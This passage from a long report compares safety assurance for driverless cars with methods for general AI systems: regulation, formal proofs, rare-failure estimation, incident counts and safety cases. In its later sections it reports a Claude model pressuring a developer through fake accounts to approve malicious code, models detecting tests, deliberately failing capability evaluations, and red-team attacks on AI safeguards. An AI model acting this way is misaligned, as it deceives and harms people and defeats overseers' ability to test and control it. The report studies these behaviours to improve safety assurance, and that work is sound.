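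A week later, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests that it must answer under oath, with penalties of up to $139 million (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*). One request concerns a standard under which the main brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control". Lambert expects Tesla to argue that rules written for human drivers do not apply to a car without a human driver.

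*Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla replied by the extended deadline of 30 October, but that the public version is a single sentence declaring the entire file confidential. Zoox had instead petitioned NHTSA and obtained approval in July, according to *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026).

NHTSA has begun work on eight sets of new rules, including ones for brake pedals and mirrors, but the existing standards remain in force until it finishes, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026). The audit will not show how well the Cybercab drives, even if it clears Tesla.

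### Permits and approvals elsewhere

Other governments examine more of the evidence before a service begins, although they differ in how much of the checking they do themselves.

| System | Evidence required | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law | The manufacturer's certificate that the vehicle meets equipment standards | NHTSA, afterwards |
| California | Test history, a description of the ODD, certifications by the company and a passenger safety plan | Department of Motor Vehicles for the car, Public Utilities Commission for paid rides |
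| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | A safety management system, simulations of proven credibility, track and road tests | A national approval authority and the testing body it appoints |
| UN regulation (not yet in force) | A safety case and the same main kinds of test | National approval authorities |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Evidence that the car can drive itself safely and legally | The government, which also appoints incident inspectors |
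| China | Tests and a safety assessment, then a restricted road trial | Ministries for car models, cities for robotaxi services |

California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and full deployment, so a company has to build up a record. The state relies heavily on what companies submit and does not give the software a driving test. Waymo told the Public Utilities Commission that its own readiness evaluations guide all its driving. The state's main strength is that it can act quickly, as it did when it suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian.

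The EU regulation is unusual in having an indicative numerical target, one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify a different measure. At 30 mph, that is one death per 300 million miles, less than a third of the US rate. A manufacturer would need to drive about 900 million miles without a death to demonstrate this by driving alone. In its original 2022 form, the regulation covers only small series of at most 1,500 cars of one type a year, so the manufacturer has to demonstrate safety through simulation, tests and analysis.

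A UN forum on vehicle rules adopted a broader framework on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their virtual test tools are credible and monitor their cars in service. The automated driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The framework uses a safety case instead of a single performance threshold (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

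The framework comes in two legal forms. One is a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale. Under a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, countries have six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, and only if no more than a fifth of the parties object, although UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. The other form, a global technical regulation, suits countries that rely on self-certification, such as the United States, where NHTSA would still have to write it into law.

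The UK Act requires safety principles under which self-driving cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act also makes it a crime for companies to give false safety information or withhold it, which addresses the kind of disclosure failure seen at Cruise. The details depend on secondary rules, and in 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole system operating in the second half of 2027.

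In China, a national trial that began in 2023 requires a carmaker and a fleet operator to apply together. After tests and a safety assessment, government ministries may approve the car model with restrictions. They approved the first two Level 3 cars in December 2025. Robotaxi companies instead get permits from individual cities, usually moving from tests with a safety driver to driverless tests and then to paid rides. Outsiders see very few of the detailed records that officials may see.

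### When the authors want the answer to be yes

People who write a safety case usually want the product to be approved, so they may look for evidence that supports its claims and stop when they have enough. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, a year after the safety case was completed, a Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the safety case had missed serious fire hazards, partly because those involved already believed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe.

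A driverless fleet with millions of miles and no injured pedestrian, like Cruise's before the dragging, invites the same belief.

One remedy is to have people write the safety case who didn't do the work it describes. At Waymo, a team led by certified safety experts writes it, the owners of the methods check it for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. Favarò and colleagues say that this separation also helps the team find defeaters, which are reasons an argument might fail. For the pedestrian claim, a defeater could be that the tests include nobody in a wheelchair. The team would then have to answer it with evidence or narrow the claim. However, all these reviewers work for Waymo and share its interest in a release.

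Outside assessors are more independent, but a company that hires its own assessor can choose one it expects to be lenient, and an audit limited to procedures may not examine the disputed evidence. Regulators could reduce both problems by appointing the assessor themselves and providing access to failed tests as well as successful ones. They could also pay a separate team to argue that the car is unsafe. That team would need engineers who understand the software nearly as well as its developers, and most of those engineers work for the developers.

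Safety performance indicators can show that a claim is mistaken even if nobody is willing to criticize it, provided that the company sets the limits in advance and reports every breach. They come too late to prevent the first failure, but they can stop the company from defending the claim for months.

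## Formal proof for AI systems without a clear specification

A safety case for a car can include proofs because some driving rules concern quantities that engineers can measure, but many rules that people want for general AI systems do not. A language model is a neural network trained on text to produce text. When it acts as an agent, software carries out some of its output as actions, such as sending an email, running a program or paying a bill. A developer might want to prove that such an agent never misleads its user. The table compares what that proof would need with what the RSS proof about following distance needed.

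| What a proof needs | "Keep this distance" | "Do not mislead the user" |
|---|---|---|
| A specification | An inequality between speeds and positions | No agreed formula |
| A model of the world | Limits on how hard cars brake and accelerate | What the user believes, and how each answer changes it |
| A system small enough to analyse | A simple braking controller and a switch | A network with billions of parameters |

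### The case for guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of the most dangerous AI systems should have to supply a safety specification, a world model and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification within that model, or gives an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

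Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that tests cannot rule out failures that testers did not find. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A system might also detect that it is being tested and behave well only then. They point to bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. The comparison supports good models more than proofs, since bridge engineers also rely on measured materials and wide safety margins.

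Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that powerful AI should run only as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Secure hardware would block any other code. A neural network could discover the algorithm, but the deployed program would generally be ordinary code. Nobody would need to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because a program of about 300 lines can check it.

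They also argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find. The argument is sound for an exactly stated property of a computer with a finite number of states, but it doesn't help with a property that nobody has managed to state.

### Writing a formula for "misleading"

Suppose a user asks an agent for a hotel room that she can cancel next week. The agent recommends one with "free cancellation", which is true, but only until midnight tonight. A rule against false statements would allow this message. If a rule required the agent to state every condition, the agent could comply by pasting in 40 pages of terms, and the user might still miss the deadline. A program could easily check that the deadline appears beside the words "free cancellation", but that check covers only one way to mislead someone about one kind of booking.

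Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" has disputed borderline cases, and that whether advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the world. A developer could instead require the AI never to give advice it believes is harmful, but would then need a reliable way to find out what a neural network believes. Substitutes that are easier to measure often fail once a system optimises for them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, an agent rewarded for bookings could satisfy the rule about "free cancellation" by writing "cancel at no cost" instead.

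One of their replies is to specify how the whole system should behave. Engineers do this for cars because they cannot define a pedestrian in pixels. It also works for an agent when the bad outcome is a deleted file or an unauthorised payment. It does not solve the hotel example, because the bad outcome there is a false belief in the user's mind, which is as hard to define as a misleading message.

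They also suggest putting a neural network inside the formula. A developer could train a classifier to recognise misleading messages, then prove that the agent's software never sends one that the classifier rejects. That would be fairly easy to prove, but the proof would protect users only to the extent that the classifier is accurate. Developers would have to measure that accuracy by testing, as they do for a pedestrian detector.

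Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety also require someone to formalise what the system should do. This is true of training, which needs some measure of success, but less so of testing, because people can judge individual messages without a general definition.

### Modelling what people do with an answer

Even if harm could be defined formally, a proof would need a model that predicts it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes an AI that checks orders for synthetic DNA and proves that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a critic says such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because scientists do not know the function of about 40 percent of human RNA. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal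 guarantees in its research agenda, but describes them as challenging to construct.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the system provably meets its specification within the model for n steps, then it meets the specification in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in 10,000, this gives 99 percent for 100 steps but only 37 percent for 10,000. Keeping the guarantee at 99 percent for 10,000 steps would require an error rate of about one in a million per step. Engineers may be able to show such a low rate for a well-understood machine, but it is hard to see how anyone could do so for a model of how people respond to messages.

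Another reply is to let people in the model do anything within a stated set, as reachable sets do for road users. But a pedestrian can move only a limited distance in two seconds, while there is no comparable limit on what someone can do after reading an answer. Suppose an agent warns a user which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. If the model allows the user to do anything, he might mix them on purpose, so the proof would fail and the agent could not give the warning. If the model assumes that he will use the warning sensibly, the proof does not cover misuse.

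Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible. That may be right, but the AI's own model could be spread across billions of weights in a form that no verifier can analyse. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review, concludes that accurate predictions alone do not establish safety, because errors in memory, planning or execution can still lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that software can formally analyse. Researchers have shown that parts of this are feasible, but the whole is still a research plan.

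The most persuasive reply from proponents of formal proof is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and these are at least explicit in a world model. In RSS, anyone can see the assumed braking limit and argue that it is too low. But an explicit assumption can still be false, so the word "guarantee" is too strong wherever the model is weak.

### The largest transformers with proofs

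Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in small pieces called tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token messages. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every one. A proof is practical only if a compact rule describes the set of inputs, such as all messages that follow a certain template.

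Larger neural networks are also harder to verify, but there is no simple size limit. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) says that beyond roughly 10 million parameters, verifiers run out of time or give bounds too loose to be useful. Yet the 2026 verification contest included proofs about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, for very small changes to its input. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) computed bounds for a network with more than a billion weights, but it had only one hidden layer, and they did not test transformers.

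Proofs about what a transformer has learned cover only toy tasks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers. They reverse-engineered the networks and used what they learned to prove lower limits on the networks' accuracy. They tried 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random starting points. A better understanding of a network led to shorter proofs and tighter limits, but small errors without a pattern accumulated and made short proofs difficult. The task also had a perfect specification, since everyone agrees which number is the largest.

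The largest transformers with published proofs appear to be those in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026). Its tool, Emerge, proves that two implementations of the same language model are equivalent, so engineers can check that rewriting a model's code to make it faster has not changed its results. The proofs took 11 seconds for a version of GPT-2 with 70 million parameters and just under six minutes for a Mistral model with 12 billion.

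Such large proofs are possible because one implementation serves as the specification for the other, so nobody has to define what counts as a good answer. An equivalent model will therefore reproduce any misleading answers the original gives users.

### Software that AI writes and proves

AI has greatly reduced the work needed to prove that ordinary software is correct. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Nora Ammann (2026) illustrates how much work this took before with seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to memory and devices). Its proof took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years. The results can be very strong, though. Between 2012 and 2017, a US defence research programme called HACMS built verified flight-control software, including some for a manned helicopter,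 that expert attackers could not break.

Ammann reports two newer results. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, off-the-shelf AI models wrote code and proved it correct for 82 percent of the tasks in one proof language, 44 percent in another and 27 percent in a third. In 2026, a team at the Lean FRO, which develops the proof language Lean, used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a data compression library found on almost every computer. They proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original data.

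That requirement is useful but incomplete, because a program that returned every file unchanged would meet it without compressing anything. Engineers can easily add what is missing, such as the file format that other programs expect, because they know what compression is for. They do not know which further requirements would complete a definition of "do not mislead the user", and producing proofs faster does not help them find out.

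AI is also less reliable at turning ordinary language into a formal specification. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of ways to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in language-model agents. On one benchmark, only 25 to 34 percent of the models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A proof based on one of the other translations could be valid but verify the wrong requirement.

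Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict. For instance, it could find a hotel message that is misleading under one definition and honest under another. Someone would still have to decide which definition was right. Tegmark and Omohundro likewise want humans to stay in charge of specifications, with AI helping them notice what they have left out.

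Some researchers hope to turn a neural network's skills into ordinary code that they can verify. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which software extracted an addition algorithm from a trained network and rewrote it in Python. His team then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The *Singapore Consensus* suggests that this approach might not work for some skills, since a physicist can usually program a method for steering a rocket but not the method by which she recognises her mother.

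### Proved code on a real machine

A correct proof about a program can fail to protect the computer that runs it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. For example, a program can read one row of memory so rapidly that bits flip in the next row, which violates an assumption of the proof. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* describes a malicious compiler (the software that translates a program for the machine) that inserts a backdoor after someone has proved the original program clean.

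Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the proofs to the hardware and add sensors that erase secret keys if anyone tampers with it. This would make attacks harder, but someone must still confirm that the device in use matches the one in the proof. An inspector can test whether a particular car brakes as hard as its proof assumes, but a person using a chatbot over the internet cannot tell which model the company's servers are running. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann treats this as an open problem for the research programme she directs.

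### Safeguarded AI's change of direction

That programme, Safeguarded AI, is the largest test of these ideas discussed here. ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is spending £59 million on it from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. The programme originally aimed to use AI in areas such as energy grids and clinical trials, with a "gatekeeper" that would let the AI act only with a mathematical safety guarantee. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade others to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

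In November 2025 ARIA stopped the £18 million machine-learning part of the programme before choosing a team. Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later cancelled the second phase of its work on physical applications. Ammann wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely.

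The programme now builds open-source tools that AI agents can use to write and check proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it is also putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code in Android devices. In an earlier project, a team interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. ARIA does not report a general AI system that operates behind a gatekeeper.

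The stated reason for the change was the speed of AI progress, so it is not evidence that the original idea was impossible. But it moves the programme towards problems with clearer specifications. "Nobody gets in without a valid password" is much easier to formalise than "this advice does no harm". Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so the programme is also developing ways for people to check these.

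### Proved limits around an unproved agent

The simplex architecture for cars, in which a simple verified controller can take over from a complex one, has a counterpart for AI agents. For example, if an agent can use a company's email and bank account, software between the agent and these tools could block access to the payroll folder and hold any payment above £200 until a person confirms it. Engineers can prove that this software enforces both rules whatever the language model outputs.

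*Containment Verification* (2026) develops proofs of this kind. They cover only rules about the agent's actions, the details of those actions and the state of the system, so they can cover the payment limit but not "send no misleading emails". The proofs also apply to a model of the software that omits timing and hardware faults. A badly written rule can pass verification but leave the running system unmonitored. For example, the payment rule would be useless if the software classified bank transfers as something other than payments. Developers therefore need to check that each rule can be triggered.

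A rule about single actions may also miss a harmful series of actions. An agent limited to £200 per payment could make ten payments of £150, unless another rule limits the daily total. Dantas and colleagues found that existing guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. In one study of a household agent, monitoring cut unsafe actions by 65 percent. In another study, a filter blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions by agents that carried out transactions. But in most settings those agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues give most of the main findings in this field their lowest rating for certainty, so these figures could change a lot. The filter in SANDRA did much better in simulated traffic, where a few measurable quantities describe every way to collide.

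Any such filter must also reject some safe behaviour. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents this limit as a theorem. For instance, a program that deletes files only if it finds a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture is safe if the conjecture is true. A checker can approve the program only if the checker's rules are strong enough to prove the conjecture. Such rejections are tolerable if developers write programs with verification in mind, just as passengers can tolerate a car that sometimes brakes unnecessarily.

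The fallback needs to be designed as carefully as the filter. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a moving car needs a trustworthy backup, and stopping an agent can be harmful too. An agent stopped halfway through moving customer records between two databases might leave some records in neither. Database transactions prevent this because they either finish completely or leave everything as it was, and engineers can prove that the code does this. Nobody can reliably undo an email after delivery, so the software has to hold it until a rule or a person approves it.

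## Testing, incident records and safety cases for general AI systems

Developers can test an AI system, count its failures and base a safety argument on the results even when nobody can write the specification that a proof would need. These methods work for driverless cars partly because driving has several features that make them easier to apply. Language models and the agents built on them often lack those features.

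| What helps with cars | Do general AI systems have it? |
|---|---|
| A recognisable failure, such as a collision | Sometimes. A deleted database is obvious, but a misleading answer may not be |
| A unit of exposure, the mile | Partly. Anyone can count messages, but one may ask for a synonym and the next for a bank transfer |
| A bounded domain | Rarely. Users bring new tasks, and some deliberately try to cause failures |
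| A human benchmark | For some tasks. Nobody records how often human advisers mislead people |
| Frequent minor failures related to rare grave ones | Minor failures are plentiful, but their relation to catastrophes is unknown |
| The same behaviour in tests and in service | Not reliably |
| Damage limited enough for gradual release | Usually, but perhaps not for the worst failures |

Cars do not fully meet the fifth condition either, because near misses are a poor guide to crashes. US police do record about 170 crashes for every fatal one, which gives researchers a ratio to start from, but no comparable figure exists for AI.

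### Forecasting failures too rare to see in a test

ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*). At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 2,500 times a day. By the rule of three, a test of 3,000 messages with no failures rules out only failure rates above one in 1,000.

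Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. The researchers measure the highest probabilities in a small test and extrapolate to a much larger number of queries.

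Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict record floods, suggests that for high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

Suppose the worst query in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method predicts that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries.

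| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The queries in the main experiment were requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 percent across all the test sizes they tried. The average error was a factor of about 50, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 percent must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method underestimated the risk, the more dangerous kind of error, in only 34 percent of cases.

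Queries that each look safe can also add up to a large risk. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 63 percent.

Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of a particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any answers. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, Jones and colleagues correctly predicted 75 percent of the time whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. They also forecast how often a model would choose multiple-choice answers that involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown, and their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. They caution that a model may behave differently outside multiple-choice questions.

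The method assumes that future queries will resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they differ, and people who want dangerous instructions try something else when one approach fails. The forecasts also covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test, whereas ChatGPT receives 2.5 million times as many messages in a day as there are queries in a 1,000-query test.

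### Estimates for one-in-a-billion events

Researchers can check estimates of much rarer events if the events are simple enough. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, fed random strings of tokens into three tiny transformers and estimated how often a chosen token would be the model's top prediction for the next token. They first ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input to find the true frequencies, and picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then limited each estimation method to the computation needed for 65,536 runs, in which ordinary sampling would usually find no example.

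Importance sampling, which is also used to estimate crash rates in simulated traffic, gave the best estimates. Wu and Hilton also tried methods that do not need to find an input that causes the failure. One of them records the network's internal activity in many runs and splits each record into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part as if the two were independent, so 65,000 records produce about 4 billion artificial ones. This method was less accurate than importance sampling, but it could still work when no search can find such an input.

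*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling over inputs often finds no trigger for the rarest targets and so estimates their probability as zero. Simulated traffic can mislead testers in the same way if the search misses a kind of crash. The paper instead divides a rare event into stages. If one run in 1,000 reaches the first stage, one in 1,000 of those reaches the second, and one in 1,000 of those reaches the third, the event has a probability of one in a billion, but each stage is common enough to measure.

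*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a language model's own randomness makes it fail on a fixed prompt. The researchers train an altered copy of the model to fail often, then weight each of the copy's answers by how likely the original was to produce it. The weights can be computed exactly because a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. Car testers have to take the corresponding probabilities from a traffic model, which may be wrong.

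For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method needed on average less than 1/800 as much computation as ordinary sampling, including the computation used to train the copy. With 128 answers per estimate from GPT-2 Small, 95 percent of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk. But the larger of the two models had only 2.6 billion parameters, and the "failure" was a particular token appearing in a short text. Yang and colleagues chose this kind of event because they could calculate the true probabilities. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 billion answers to check the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to within 10 percent.

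Liu, Didier and colleagues avoid training an altered copy of the model. Their program starts many answers at once, pauses them at intervals and uses the model's internal activity to group those that seem about equally likely to end in a failure. It then copies the answers that seem more likely to fail and drops some of the rest. If two of 1,000 partial answers look dangerous, the program could replace those two with 500 copies, each with a weight of 1/250,000, so that together they still represent 0.2 percent of all answers. Poor grouping makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

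All these methods need a reliable way to recognise a failure. For realistic failures, this is usually a second AI model that judges the answers. Suppose the real failure rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. A million answers would then produce about 1,000 false alarms and one real failure, so the estimated failure rate would mostly reflect the judge's mistakes, however efficient the sampling is.

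### Stress testing with likely prompts

Adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most likely way a car could crash, also has a version for language models. In *ASTPrompter* (2024), Hardy, Liu and colleagues at Stanford train one language model to provoke another. The two models continue a harmless Reddit conversation for three turns, with the attacker going first. The attacker earns rewards for drawing harmful replies and for using text to which the tested model assigns a high probability. A third model, Llama Guard, judges harm.

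The second reward serves the same purpose as the penalty for improbable events in the driving version. Without it, the attacker might find gibberish that causes harmful replies but that no ordinary user would type and a simple filter could block.

Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gave harmful replies to the attacker 39 percent of the time, compared with 7.4 percent for the best other method. The attacker's text was only slightly less likely than text from an untrained attacker. But Hardy and colleagues ran the experiment only once. The average harm score for the same pair of models was 0.43 in this experiment and 0.23 in another, where the settings may have differed.

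The tested models had not yet had the safety training that developers give to chatbots, so the 39 percent figure is weak evidence about a finished product. "Likely" means likely according to the tested model, which is not the same as common among real users. As with cars, the search finds examples of failures for developers to fix but does not measure how often failures happen in use.

### Incident reports without a mileage

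Two US states have laws on reporting serious AI incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours.

The threshold for reporting incidents under SB 53 is much higher than for driverless cars, where NHTSA's reports include minor scrapes. A critical safety incident under the law generally involves death, injury or a materially increased risk of catastrophe, so a regulator will see few of the minor failures that might give early warning.

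Neither law requires companies to report how much their systems are used along with the incidents. NHTSA's order doesn't require mileage either, but Waymo publishes its own. An AI company might report five incidents one year and ten the next. Its incident rate per hour doubled if its agents worked the same number of hours in both years, but fell by 80 percent if they worked ten times as many hours in the second.

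Choosing the right unit is also harder than with cars. This shows in three counts of incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models affected real people or outside systems during tests. The first count comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and appears in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other two come from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

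| What the count covers | Incidents | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| 43 runs of a UK cybersecurity test with internet access | 9 runs with unsanctioned actions | 1 in 5 |
| 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests that might have had internet access | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| 481 million records of many kinds of testing and training | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

The first rate is about 25 million times the last. All the UK runs used one model, Claude Mythos 5, in a task where it had the tools and a reason to overstep. In most of the 481 million records, the model probably had no such opportunity, so including them is like adding miles driven on an empty airfield. A more useful unit might be hours in which an agent has internet access and permission to run programs, though those hours would still vary in difficulty, as miles do.

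The counts may also be incomplete. Anthropic's first scan missed a group of records that contained the fourth incident. For the wide scan, software picked out 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed them. The review found no further cases of similar severity, but a reviewer from the same model family might miss the same things as the model under review.

Incidents also need a severity scale like the one for crashes, which distinguishes property damage, injury and death. In a June progress report, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, plotted incidents by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and how deceptive it was. These measures describe the agent's behaviour but may not predict the damage, because an agent can delete a database without deceiving anyone, or act deceptively and achieve nothing.

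### When a model recognises a test

A car's software generally drives the same way on a test track as on a street with the same layout. Volkswagen engineers deliberately programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests, but a language model may learn to detect tests without anyone intending it, because test questions often look artificial and its training data include descriptions of AI tests.

This makes good results hard to interpret. In the UK cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise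 evaluations more often than the company believes.

The effect on the statistics can be severe. If a model always behaves well in tests that it recognises, those tests contain no information about how it behaves elsewhere. With n tests, a share r of them recognised, and no failures, the rule of three becomes

upper limit on the failure rate = 3 / (n × (1 − r))

For 3,000 tests, the limit is one in 1,000 if the model recognises none of them as tests, one in 100 if it recognises 90 percent, and one in three if it recognises 99.7 percent. A developer who does not know r cannot calculate the limit, and running more tests of the same kind does not help. The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that the unrecognised tests are a fair sample of real use, when they may be easy ones in which nothing prompts the model to misbehave.

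The opposite mistake, treating a real system as a test, can cause harm directly. In the four incidents Anthropic found, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to real systems. Training a model to treat anything suspicious as a test could make such incidents more likely.

Tests built from records of real use contain fewer clues that they are tests. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of a catastrophic action over a range of inputs broad enough to include anything the model might encounter in use. This could reveal a model that behaves well only in tests, but their methods have so far worked only for single output tokens in tiny models. Monitoring real use avoids artificial tests, but it finds failures only after release, and a model might also behave differently if it predicts that it is being monitored.

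### Four arguments for a safety case

Safety cases for AI models have to combine all this uncertain evidence. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues distinguish four kinds of argument a developer could use. The last column of the table below adds rough counterparts from driving.

| Argument | Claim | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The AI could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried | A delivery robot is too light and slow to kill anyone |
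| Control | Other safeguards would stop it | A separate monitor can brake the car |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause a catastrophe but will not | The car drives well |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge that it is safe | None |

A safety case for a car relies mostly on the claim that it drives well. Developers of general AI systems have more often relied on the claim that the system is unable to do serious harm, which is easier to test. The UK AI Security Institute has worked on templates for several of these arguments. Goemans and colleagues, in a 2024 template on cyberattacks, divide each possible attack into steps and test the model on tasks that stand in for those steps. If the model fails the tasks even with good tools and prompting, the developer argues that it could not carry out the attack. The weak point is that testers might not have brought out the model's full ability,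 or the model might have failed on purpose.

Korbak and colleagues at the institute and elsewhere published a sketch of a control argument in 2025. A red team, playing a hostile AI, tries to get an agent to steal data despite the developer's safeguards. The argument requires evidence that the red team tried as effectively as the AI could, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test, and that the developer has extrapolated cautiously from the results. The first requirement has no real equivalent in driving, because a car's software does not try to get around its safeguards. The second corresponds to the reality gap in driving.

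### METR's review of Anthropic's report

Anthropic has published the closest thing to a complete safety case for a general AI system. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk of Anthropic's models contributing substantially to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions (actions contrary to what the developer intended) at "very low, but not fully negligible". The August 2026 report rates the risk as low, based on eight claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that unknown severe misalignment affecting most of their behaviour is very unlikely, that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm, and that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. A safety case for a car also needs that last claim, and Uber's would have failed on it because the company had overlooked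 people crossing outside crosswalks.

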